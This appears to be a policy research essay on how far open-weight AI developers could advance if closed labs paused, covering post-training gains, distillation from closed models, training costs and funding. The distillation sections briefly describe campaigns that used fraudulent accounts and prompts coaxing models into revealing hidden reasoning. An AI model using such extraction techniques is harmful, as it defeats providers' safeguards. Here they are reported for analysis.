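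A smaller company, Prime Intellect, improved on Z.ai's own post-training of a base model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Z.ai's 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air-Base on up to 512 Nvidia H200 chips. The resulting model, also called INTELLECT-3, scored 69.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, 8% above Z.ai's finished version of the same base. It also scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 and matched Z.ai's newer GLM-4.6, which has more than three times as many parameters. Prime Intellect published its training software and tasks, so other developers can repeat the process on a different base.

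### Tools and more computation per answer

Developers can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME question 64 times and took the most common answer, its score rose from 71.0% to 86.7%. Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop, which raised its number of correct answers from 15 to 17. Software around the model can help too. Composer 2 summarises its own progress when a task becomes too long for its memory, and Cursor used reinforcement learning to improve those summaries.

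*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to compare ways of improving an existing model. It covers tools, prompting, software around the model, ways of choosing among several answers, and fine-tuning on generated data. For each method, it estimates the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods had an estimated gain of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

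These gains can be converted into time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 essay, puts growth in effective compute at more than tenfold a year from base-model training alone and more than thirtyfold with post-training improvements included. At thirtyfold a year, a fivefold gain is worth

ln 5 / ln 30 ≈ 0.47 years

or nearly six months, and a twentyfold gain nearly 11 months. It would be wrong to add up the gains from all the methods, because they overlap and Davidson and colleagues measured them on different tasks. Developers also use many of them already.

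The same estimates imply that post-training supplied about a third of all progress (ln 3 / ln 30 = 0.32). If post-training were the only remaining source of progress and continued at the same rate, the speed of open progress after a stop, s, would be about one third, and a four-month lag would take a year to close. That is probably too pessimistic for 2026, because developers now put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

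### How many months a frozen base could yield

Raschka puts Kimi K3 95 days behind the closed frontier at release and K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. That means K3 matched the frontier as of 23 April 2026 and K3.1 Pro matched it as of 1 September. By this rough estimate, one round of post-training, with a change to the attention layers, produced a little over four months of frontier progress. Moonshot may have learned from newer closed models along the way, so a developer with no closed models ahead of it might have gained less.

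Later rounds would probably need much more compute. If scores rise by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and Moonshot used ten times as much reinforcement learning for K3.1 Pro as for K3, another gain of the same size would take a hundred times K3's amount, and the one after that a thousand times. Better methods and new kinds of task could reduce the compute needed. A reasonable guess is that K3's base model could yield six to twelve months of frontier progress in total, including the four or so that K3.1 Pro has already achieved.

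The remaining gain, perhaps two to eight months, is about as large as most estimates of the open-weight lag. Post-training alone could therefore bring open models roughly level with a frozen closed frontier in coding and office work, but probably not far beyond it. Catching up in science would take longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, K3.1 Pro gained only five points over K3 and still trails Claude Opus 5.5 by nine. On CritPt, it gained only two and trails by seven.

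Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that Moonshot argued open developers would reach a limit because they were applying ever more refined reinforcement learning to base models that had stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot was explaining why it had built a model almost three times that size, but the experiments with larger bases support its argument. Training an old base on new text, as Cursor did with code, can raise that limit somewhat, but the more of this training a developer does, the closer its costs come to those of building a new base model.

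## What open developers take from closed models

While Moonshot was developing Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, closed labs kept releasing stronger models that Moonshot could query, imitate and use as assistants. If open-weight progress depends on such models, slowing the closed labs would also slow open developers.

### Three kinds of dependence

The most disputed practice is training on a closed model's outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists four ways to do it. A developer can have the closed model write new problems and solutions, get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning, use it to remove errors from existing data, or have it grade the developer's own model during reinforcement learning. Grading matters most when no simple program can check the work, such as when a model has translated a whole codebase into another programming language.

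A product also shows other developers what is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Developers don't need an account with the closed company to learn this way, so blocking accounts doesn't prevent it.

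Third, open developers depend on closed models as coding and research assistants. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) says Chinese laboratories use American models to speed up their own AI research.

If the closed laboratories stopped training but kept selling their existing models, open developers could keep collecting those models' answers, copying the abilities they saw and using the models as assistants until they caught up. After that, they would have no stronger model to learn from and no proof that further progress was possible. They could still use the closed models as assistants, but losing them might not matter much by then, since K3.1 Pro already scores within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on Moonshot's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0. If the laboratories also cut off access, open developers would lose the models as both teachers and assistants while still some months behind.

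### The accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Quartz reported, Anthropic wrote to the Senate accusing Alibaba of "the largest known distillation attack" against it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the four companies' total at about 45 million exchanges but stresses that nobody has independently verified the counts.

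A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* summarises the allegations against each company.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Allegations by the US agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Distilled Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
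| MiniMax | 13 million | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement learning data |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Ran campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok from late 2024 |
| Z.ai | – | Took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |
| StepFun | – | Extracted reasoning and coding ability in late 2025 and early 2026 |

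Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so customers there use proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, infrastructure and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

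These details make it likely that large-scale collection took place, even though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. They don't show how much the collected answers improved any finished model. Anthropic can count requests, but it can't see which answers a developer used for training. Proxy services also mix distillation requests with those from ordinary customers.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open-source Olmo 3 model, estimated how much text the February figures represent. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total is between 150 and 400 billion tokens, of which Moonshot's share would be 34 to 85 billion. The total is far less than the 15.5 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained Kimi K2, but far more than the 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert considers DeepSeek's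 150,000 exchanges negligible. A small, well-chosen set could still help in a narrow field, though, since s1 learned a good deal from only 1,000 examples.

### The denials

According to The Next Web, a Chinese embassy spokesman called the agencies' allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must then have trained a frontier model in 15 days, the time between Fable's public release on 1 July and K3's launch (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

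scaling01 puts Fable 5's launch 37 days before K3's. Export controls took Fable off the market for several weeks that summer, so Xian was probably counting from its return. Neither interval leaves time to build K3 around Fable's answers, though Moonshot could have added some late in post-training. In Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, the conclusion is that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. Older Claude models had much more time to influence it, and Anthropic had made its accusation about Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges five months before K3 came out.

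The Chinese columnist She Zongming (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot also said K3's improvement came mainly from its own architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models. The architecture claim is credible, because a closed model's answers don't reveal how its layers work. But a developer can still train a model with an original design on answers from another company's model, so Moonshot's statement and Anthropic's accusation could both be true.

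### What a student gains from a teacher

DeepSeek provided the best-known public measurements when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen models on the outputs of R1. Epoch AI compares the results, in per cent:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 |
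| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 |

No student matched R1, and the smallest fell far short. The students still did well for the compute they used. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the base-training compute on GPQA and far more on MATH, an easier mathematics test. The savings differ so much between the two tests that it is hard to give a general figure. From this and a few other cases, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further across a broad range of skills, which isn't enough to make up for having a tenth as much compute.

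Alibaba reported that, for its Qwen3 models, distilling a large model into smaller ones took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). But Alibaba owned the large model, so it could train the smaller ones on the probability the large model gave to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model normally gets only the finished text, which provides less training information per answer.

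Closed laboratories also hide most of their models' reasoning and show users a summary. OpenAI tested how much this protects them, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November account of its defences. Researchers trained one copy of a student model on a teacher's full reasoning and another on the summaries and final answers. The first copy generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Both copies learned from the teacher, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the student would have lost without one. The result does explain why developers try so hard to get hidden reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer and write it out step by step.

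### Whether a student can pass its teacher

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei said that distillation can help Chinese developers get close to the American frontier but not match or pass it. He added that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. The White House made a similar argument in an April memo, writing that copied models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

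That is plausible for a developer that only imitates a teacher model, but developers can also select which of the teacher's answers to train on. Suppose a teacher solves 40% of a set of programming problems on the first try. If its attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed on every problem, four tries per problem will produce at least one working solution for about 87% of them. A developer that tests the programs and keeps only those that work can train its student on better answers than the teacher usually gives.

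Student models have surpassed their teachers. Lambert cites a Claude Sonnet model that moved ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 to argue against the White House memo. These cases are weak evidence that an open developer could take the overall lead, because Anthropic had full access to Opus and Lebovic's example covers only one field.

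The more important objection to Amodei's view is Lambert's. He argues that distilled answers mainly give a model a start in a new field, and that a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning produces most of the final performance. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher model cannot make for it. Lambert therefore expects distillation to matter less over time. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils. Beren thinks Chinese laboratories could pay human experts for similar data, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

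CNAS replies that capable companies in a fierce market would hardly run these campaigns unless they were worthwhile. That is a good argument that closed models' answers are worth their low price, but not that developers need them. CNAS also observes that China has few firms selling expert data, but that may just be because the answers have been so cheap.

The teacher also needn't be the newest closed model. Lambert reports that builders of open training sets have struggled to get better results from the strongest models, and that a smaller model is often the best teacher. The teacher can be an open model too. Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. After a stop, open developers could keep learning from each other's models and from answers they have already stored from older closed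 models.

### The autumn of 2026

Closed laboratories made distillation harder in 2026, which offers a rough natural experiment. By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about suspected campaigns, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI banned more accounts in the summer, sometimes tens of thousands a week.

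Chinese developers then released only fast, cheap "Flash" models for more than two months, according to She Zongming, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all launched new flagships. The gap between the best open and closed models on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index reached 12 points. Some observers concluded that the bans had taken away open developers' means of advancing. K3.1 Pro cut the gap to three points in late October, which She Zongming treats as proof that Chinese progress doesn't depend entirely on distillation.

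The pause itself is doubtful. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a large and very capable model. Moonshot had hardly slowed either, since K3 came 87 days after Kimi K2.6 and K3.1 Pro came 99 days after K3. A handful of companies could easily go two months without releasing a flagship because of chance or scarce chips.

It is also unclear whether Moonshot had lost access. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes an operation that manipulated the company's models into reproducing their hidden reasoning. OpenAI traced the earliest activity to the first week of July and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot, though Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for the link. If the link is real, Moonshot may have trained K3.1 Pro partly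 on answers it collected that summer. OpenAI's claim is also one of the main pieces of evidence that Moonshot depends on closed models, so the case for that dependence is weaker if the claim is wrong.

The defences in place in the autumn didn't stop open-weight progress. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro was even closer to the closed frontier at release than K3 had been. But one company's model can't show what would happen if the defences worked. K3.1 Pro also relied on a base model from before the autumn and on much more reinforcement learning, the stage where a teacher model probably matters least. New closed models also kept coming out, so Moonshot could still see what was possible. A new base model whose developer had collected no answers from closed models since the summer would be a better test.

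### How much of the lag distillation removes

There is no good estimate of how much open models gain from data distilled from closed models. CNAS explains that measuring this directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost.

Anthropic comes closest to quantifying the effect of distillation. It claims that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That forecast assumes that Washington stops chip smuggling and the use of foreign data centres as well as distillation, so we can't use it to isolate the effect of distillation.

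Cybersecurity offers some evidence of how much distillation helps open models, because closed laboratories try to block dangerous answers in that field. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that K3 did badly at hacking because Claude's safeguards had kept hacking material out of K3's training data. If so, open models should trail by much longer in cybersecurity than elsewhere. In July, AISI estimated the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, compared with four to six for general ability on Epoch AI's and CAISI's measures. By the autumn, K3.1 Pro had roughly kept that pace, even though Moonshot had removed cyber data from its training. The small difference suggests that distillation shortens the lag by only a few months. But general coding skills learned from Claude would also help with hacking, so the comparison probably understates distillation's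 effect.

Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving allows a rough calculation of what would happen at a frozen frontier. Let k be the factor by which distillation cuts the compute needed to reach the leaders' level, and g the yearly growth factor of open developers' effective compute. With the teacher's help, they would reach the frozen level early. To pass it without a stronger teacher, they would first have to make up the missing compute, which would take

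P = ln k / ln g

years. With a threefold saving and thirtyfold yearly growth, the higher of the two rates in the 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the wait is about four months. With a fivefold saving and the essay's lower rate of tenfold growth, it is a little over eight. Open developers could shorten it by using their own best models as teachers, as closed laboratories do. It would be longer if their compute grew more slowly than the leaders' has, or if they had trouble choosing a direction with nobody ahead of them. On these assumptions, losing the teacher would delay open developers once, at about the leaders' old level, and their earlier rate of progress would then resume.

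## What frontier training costs and which companies pay for open models

Open developers could resume their earlier pace after a stop only if someone kept paying for the work. The training run for a leading open-weight base model is fairly cheap, at tens of millions of dollars, but the research around it costs several times as much. Most developers cover that research with investors' money or profits from another business.

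### Compute behind open and closed models

Closed laboratories rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI marks many of its estimates for their models as speculative. It has firmer figures for open models, because developers usually disclose the model's size and the amount of training data.

| Model | Weights | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 |
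| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Closed | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 144.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of its compute, though nearly six months later. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which may have used 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) had expected the richest American laboratories to pull further ahead. One possible reason they haven't is that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute, so even a tenfold advantage in compute gives only a modest lead.

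The compute estimate for K2.5 is easy to reproduce. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and, according to AgentWiki, trained K2.5 on another 15 trillion. The model has 32 billion active parameters, and the rule of thumb that training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives a total of 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Moonshot did not disclose how many tokens it trained Kimi K3 on, or the chips and GPU-hours it used, according to Tencent Technology's guide to the model's training. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so if it was trained on 15 to 45 trillion tokens, the base run would have taken 0.9 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The same token range gives 0.5 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Amazon's Ergo, which has 55 billion active parameters. These figures exclude post-training.

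K3 was therefore probably a much bigger project than K2.5 but still smaller than GPT-5. The largest closed models have also grown. According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

### The price of one training run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations to dollars with the formula

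cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An Nvidia H800 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which Denain and Wu put at 15 to 35% for base training. They assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For K2.5, at 25% and $2.00, the calculation is

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 6.5 million GPU-hours

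6.5 million × $2.00 ≈ $13 million

The cost falls to $7 million under the most favourable assumptions and rises to $33 million under the least favourable. Under the middle assumptions, the estimates are about $20 to $65 million for K3's base run, $150 million for GPT-5 and $1.1 billion for Grok 4. OpenAI and xAI used other chips at other prices, so the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 show only the rough scale. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because much of the time goes to generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently.

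### Experiments, staff and failed runs

A developer pays for far more computing than the final training run uses. It also tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models it never releases. Some jobs fail, and chips stand idle between experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which let Denain and Wu compare them with OpenAI.

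| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If Moonshot's spending followed the same pattern as the two Chinese companies', K3 would have needed roughly $100 to $500 million of R&D compute in total.

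These shares also bear on what open developers would lose without leaders to follow. A follower that can see which ideas worked elsewhere should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. As a rough upper estimate, if MiniMax had to spend as much on experiments as OpenAI does for every dollar of final training, its R&D compute spending would rise from $141 million to about $330 million. That would be a serious increase for MiniMax but a small sum by industry standards.

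Developers also pay for salaries, data and serving customers. Z.ai reported a loss of almost $500 million on revenue of about $107 million for 2025, which implies costs of around $600 million. Its final training runs in the year to June 2025 cost about $27 million. The two periods only partly overlap, and some of the loss may be an accounting charge, but the final runs were clearly a small part of its costs.

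Leading would cost an open developer much more than following. If a run the size of Grok 4's costs $1.1 billion and uses a tenth of the R&D compute budget, the whole budget is $11 billion. Better methods and newer chips would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot, but staying ahead for several years would still take billions of dollars, whereas hundreds of millions have been enough to follow.

### Why a company would give a model away

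AI models and the chips that run them are complements, meaning that people use them together and a lower price for one raises demand for the other. The newsletter A Letter a Day calls it "layer defense" when a company funds free products in a neighbouring market to protect its own, and puts Nvidia's investment in open-weight models at $26 billion.

Suppose a customer spends $100 on a closed model, of which $40 pays for computing and $60 is the developer's margin. An equally good free model would remove most of the margin. If the customer still spent $100, it would buy two and a half times as much computing. If it wanted only the same number of answers, it would save $60 and the chip maker would gain nothing. Free models therefore pay off for a chip maker mainly if cheaper AI makes people use much more of it.

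Nvidia has a second reason to pay for open models. The thousands of companies that run them on their own machines have much less power to bargain over prices or switch to chips designed by Google or Amazon than a few closed laboratories with huge orders do.

### Start-ups that depend on investors

Moonshot sells access to the same models it gives away, so it has no separate product to protect. Its annual recurring revenue (its current sales rate projected over a full year) passed $300 million in mid-June 2026, according to *Kimi估值升至315亿美元 ARR突破3亿美元 API收入增长400%* (李, 2026). More than 70% of that came from its API. By August, Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue above $65 billion.

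Releasing its weights for free has brought Moonshot attention and users, but it also lets other companies earn money from its work. Fireworks and Together AI, which run open models for customers, have each passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026). *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, by the investor Heavybit, reports that Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's K2.5, was aiming for about $6 billion of revenue in 2026. None of these three companies had to finance the Chinese base models they use.

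Investors have filled the gap. In July 2026, after K3's launch, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, having first sought $1 to $2 billion. It then sought more at a $50 billion valuation ahead of a planned Hong Kong listing, according to *China's Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The July money alone could pay for several projects like K3. But the $35 billion valuation was more than 100 times the June revenue rate, so it depended on future growth.

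In Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, Nathan Lambert argued that only a group of companies sharing the cost could fund near-frontier open models in the long run. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition is an attempt to start such a group with one company's money. Lambert also described Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai as precarious, because publishing their best models competes with building products that earn revenue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of that year, and the effects to appear in their models three to nine months later.

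Moonshot's July funding round counts against that forecast but doesn't refute it. Investors were paying for a company that had almost caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and they might offer less money after a weaker model.

If closed rivals had to slow down, Moonshot would find it easier to raise money and attract customers, but it might not be able to serve them. It suspended new subscriptions after K3's launch because the rush of users strained its computing capacity, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026). Chips that serve customers aren't available for training, so a surge in users could delay the next model.

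The other Chinese start-ups would benefit in different ways. Z.ai and MiniMax are listed, so they can sell new shares when their price rises, but their shareholders may object to giving away the best product. MiniMax has some protection because its Hailuo video models brought in about a third of its 2025 revenue. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early work, so it long had less need for outside investors. By June 2026 it was seeking a $59 billion valuation, according to *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). DeepSeek's independence would have made it the most likely to keep publishing regardless of profit, but new investors could weaken that independence.

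### Companies with something else to sell

Amazon released Ergo, its first in-house open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team behind it was only 11 months old and that Amazon's earlier Nova models were closed. Amazon explained that customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026).

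The model also helps to sell Amazon's cloud services and chips. Anyone can download Ergo, but Amazon has optimised it for its own Trainium chips. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), was unsure how easily it would initially run elsewhere. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that it generates 2,200 tokens a second on Amazon's newest hardware and just over 400 in the standard cloud version.

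But Amazon also earns money from other companies' open models. TechRepublic's *AWS re:Invent Day 2* reported that in December 2025 Amazon added 18 of them to Bedrock, its service for running AI models. A good free model from Moonshot or Mistral serves much the same purpose as Ergo, so Amazon has less reason to pay for the best model in the world. Amazon isn't close to having the best model now. On its own private set of very long software tasks, Ergo solved 20.5% and K3.1 Pro 13.1%, while Claude Fable 5.2 solved 72.6% (Amazon, 2026).

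In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion to OpenAI, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*. If closed laboratories slowed, both companies would lose on those stakes and on large orders for chips and cloud computing, but they would also have more reason to create demand elsewhere. Nvidia probably has the most durable motive of any funder, since it sells chips whether or not a closed leader exists. Its $26 billion is also more than seven times Moonshot's July round. But Nvidia hasn't shown that it wants to build the strongest model. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra solved only 4.1% of a second, somewhat easier set of Amazon's private software tasks, compared with 58.6% for K3.1 Pro.

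Alibaba also uses free models to attract developers to its cloud, but it no longer publishes some of its best ones. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API. Qwen3.8 27B, a more recent open release, is small enough to run on a single powerful machine. If American rivals had to stop, Alibaba could sell its closed models to their customers and would have little reason to publish them.

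Meta went further in this direction, then partly reversed course. It earns its money from advertising, so it could give Llama away without losing a product, and it gained from others' improvements. Lambert recalls that researchers in the United States and China used Llama for their experiments when it was the best open model, and that Qwen has since taken its place. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without publishing its weights, but it published the weights of a later version in October. A rule that restricted closed frontier models would probably apply to Muse Wonder, which is still closed. Meta might then put more work into its open models, or it might have less reason to spend so much on AI.

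Mistral in France and Reflection in the United States offer an alternative to both Chinese models and American closed ones. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, led Mistral's largest funding round in 2025, and Nvidia led Reflection's that year. Governments are natural customers for both companies, since Lambert expects nations that want their own AI to start from open models. A slowdown in the United States would increase that demand, and Mistral, being European, could escape a limit imposed only by the United States. But neither company is ready to take over. On the set of tasks where K3.1 Pro solved 58.6%, Mistral Large 4 solved 39.4% and Reflection's Beam 26.4%.

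### How much money could move

Businesses were already turning to open models in the summer of 2026. The chief executive of the software company Kong said in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that use had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". An unnamed investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries.

If a slowdown shifted a small share of closed developers' revenue and funding to open-weight start-ups, they could afford research on a far larger scale than today's. Five percent of Anthropic's annual recurring revenue would be more than $3 billion, over ten times Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June. A tenth of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February would be three times Moonshot's July round.

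If a limit on training slowed the closed laboratories, their customers would not all leave at once, because the laboratories could still sell their existing models, which would remain the best available for some months. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that businesses using open models tend to keep one that works well enough because switching is expensive. Many users of closed models would presumably be just as reluctant to switch. An export ban or a withdrawal of products would shift demand much faster, since customers would have no choice.

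Revenue also shrinks when customers move to a cheaper product. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that open models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. At a fiftieth of the price, all the work that Anthropic now does for $65 billion would bring in $1.3 billion, and hosts such as Fireworks would take part of that. At a tenth of the price, it would bring in $6.5 billion. Usage would grow as prices fell, but at that price it would have to grow tenfold to keep revenue constant.

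Falling margins could be a serious obstacle to open progress beyond the old frontier. Closed laboratories can earn high margins because their models do things that cheaper ones can't. Once open models matched a frozen frontier, hosts would compete to run them and margins would fall for everyone. Anyone who still wanted to train a $1 billion model would need either a subsidy from chip revenue, cloud revenue or a government, or a new lead that customers would pay for.

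New funding also takes time to improve models. Lambert estimates that even investment that moved on the day of the stop would take three to nine months to produce better models. Developers would therefore mostly use money they had already raised to build the first models that caught up.

### Whether a new leader would keep publishing weights

A company behind the frontier gives away relatively little when it publishes a model, because customers can already buy something better, while a leader would give away what sets it apart. OpenAI followed this pattern in August 2025, when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b but kept those of GPT-5, launched two days later, private. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-120b.

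Meta and Alibaba began withholding stronger models even though each has a large business that could fund free releases. Moonshot has less other income to fund them, so it would probably come under pressure sooner to do the same. If its K4 were the best model in the world, Moonshot could charge a high price for access, but publishing the weights would let Fireworks and Together AI offer the same model for less.

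Companies also have less reason to publish their models when there is no closed leader to undercut. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach considers two explanations for Chinese releases. China may be deliberately making models cheap because so much of the American market is betting on them, or its laboratories may simply want developers, usage and prestige. The first motive would fade if the American companies stopped frontier development. Laboratories would still want users and prestige, but a laboratory with the world's best model gets plenty of attention without giving it away.

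Competition could keep some of the weights open. If Moonshot closed its best model, DeepSeek or Z.ai could win over developers by publishing one nearly as good. Nvidia and the cloud companies could also fund open models to avoid depending on a new leader in Beijing that kept its weights closed. These pressures would probably sustain strong open models a few months behind the frontier, much as they do now. They would be less likely to make a company publish the world's most expensive model as soon as it was finished.

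Delaying the publication of weights is the most plausible compromise. Moonshot waited 12 days to publish the weights of K3.1 Pro, and Meta waited about six months with Muse Spark. A new leader could use a similar delay to recover part of its costs while its model was still unmatched. The length of the delay would matter little to anyone hoping to slow AI development, because the frontier would have kept moving even if the new leader never published its weights.

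## Training with public money or pooled computers

If no company will pay to train a frontier model and publish its weights, governments or charities might pay instead, or many smaller contributors might pool their computers. Europe's public computing centres already own enough chips for a pretraining run as large as Kimi K3's probably was. Training on pooled computers also works, but the largest such run finished so far used about a thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

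### Public and charitable money

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, makes the open-source Olmo models. In August 2025, it announced an award of $75 million from the US National Science Foundation and $77 million from the chip maker Nvidia (Ai2, 2025). *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* (Peddie) describes it as a five-year effort. That makes about $30 million a year, a seventh of what Z.ai spent on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, the whole award would pay for about one final training run of GPT-5's estimated size.

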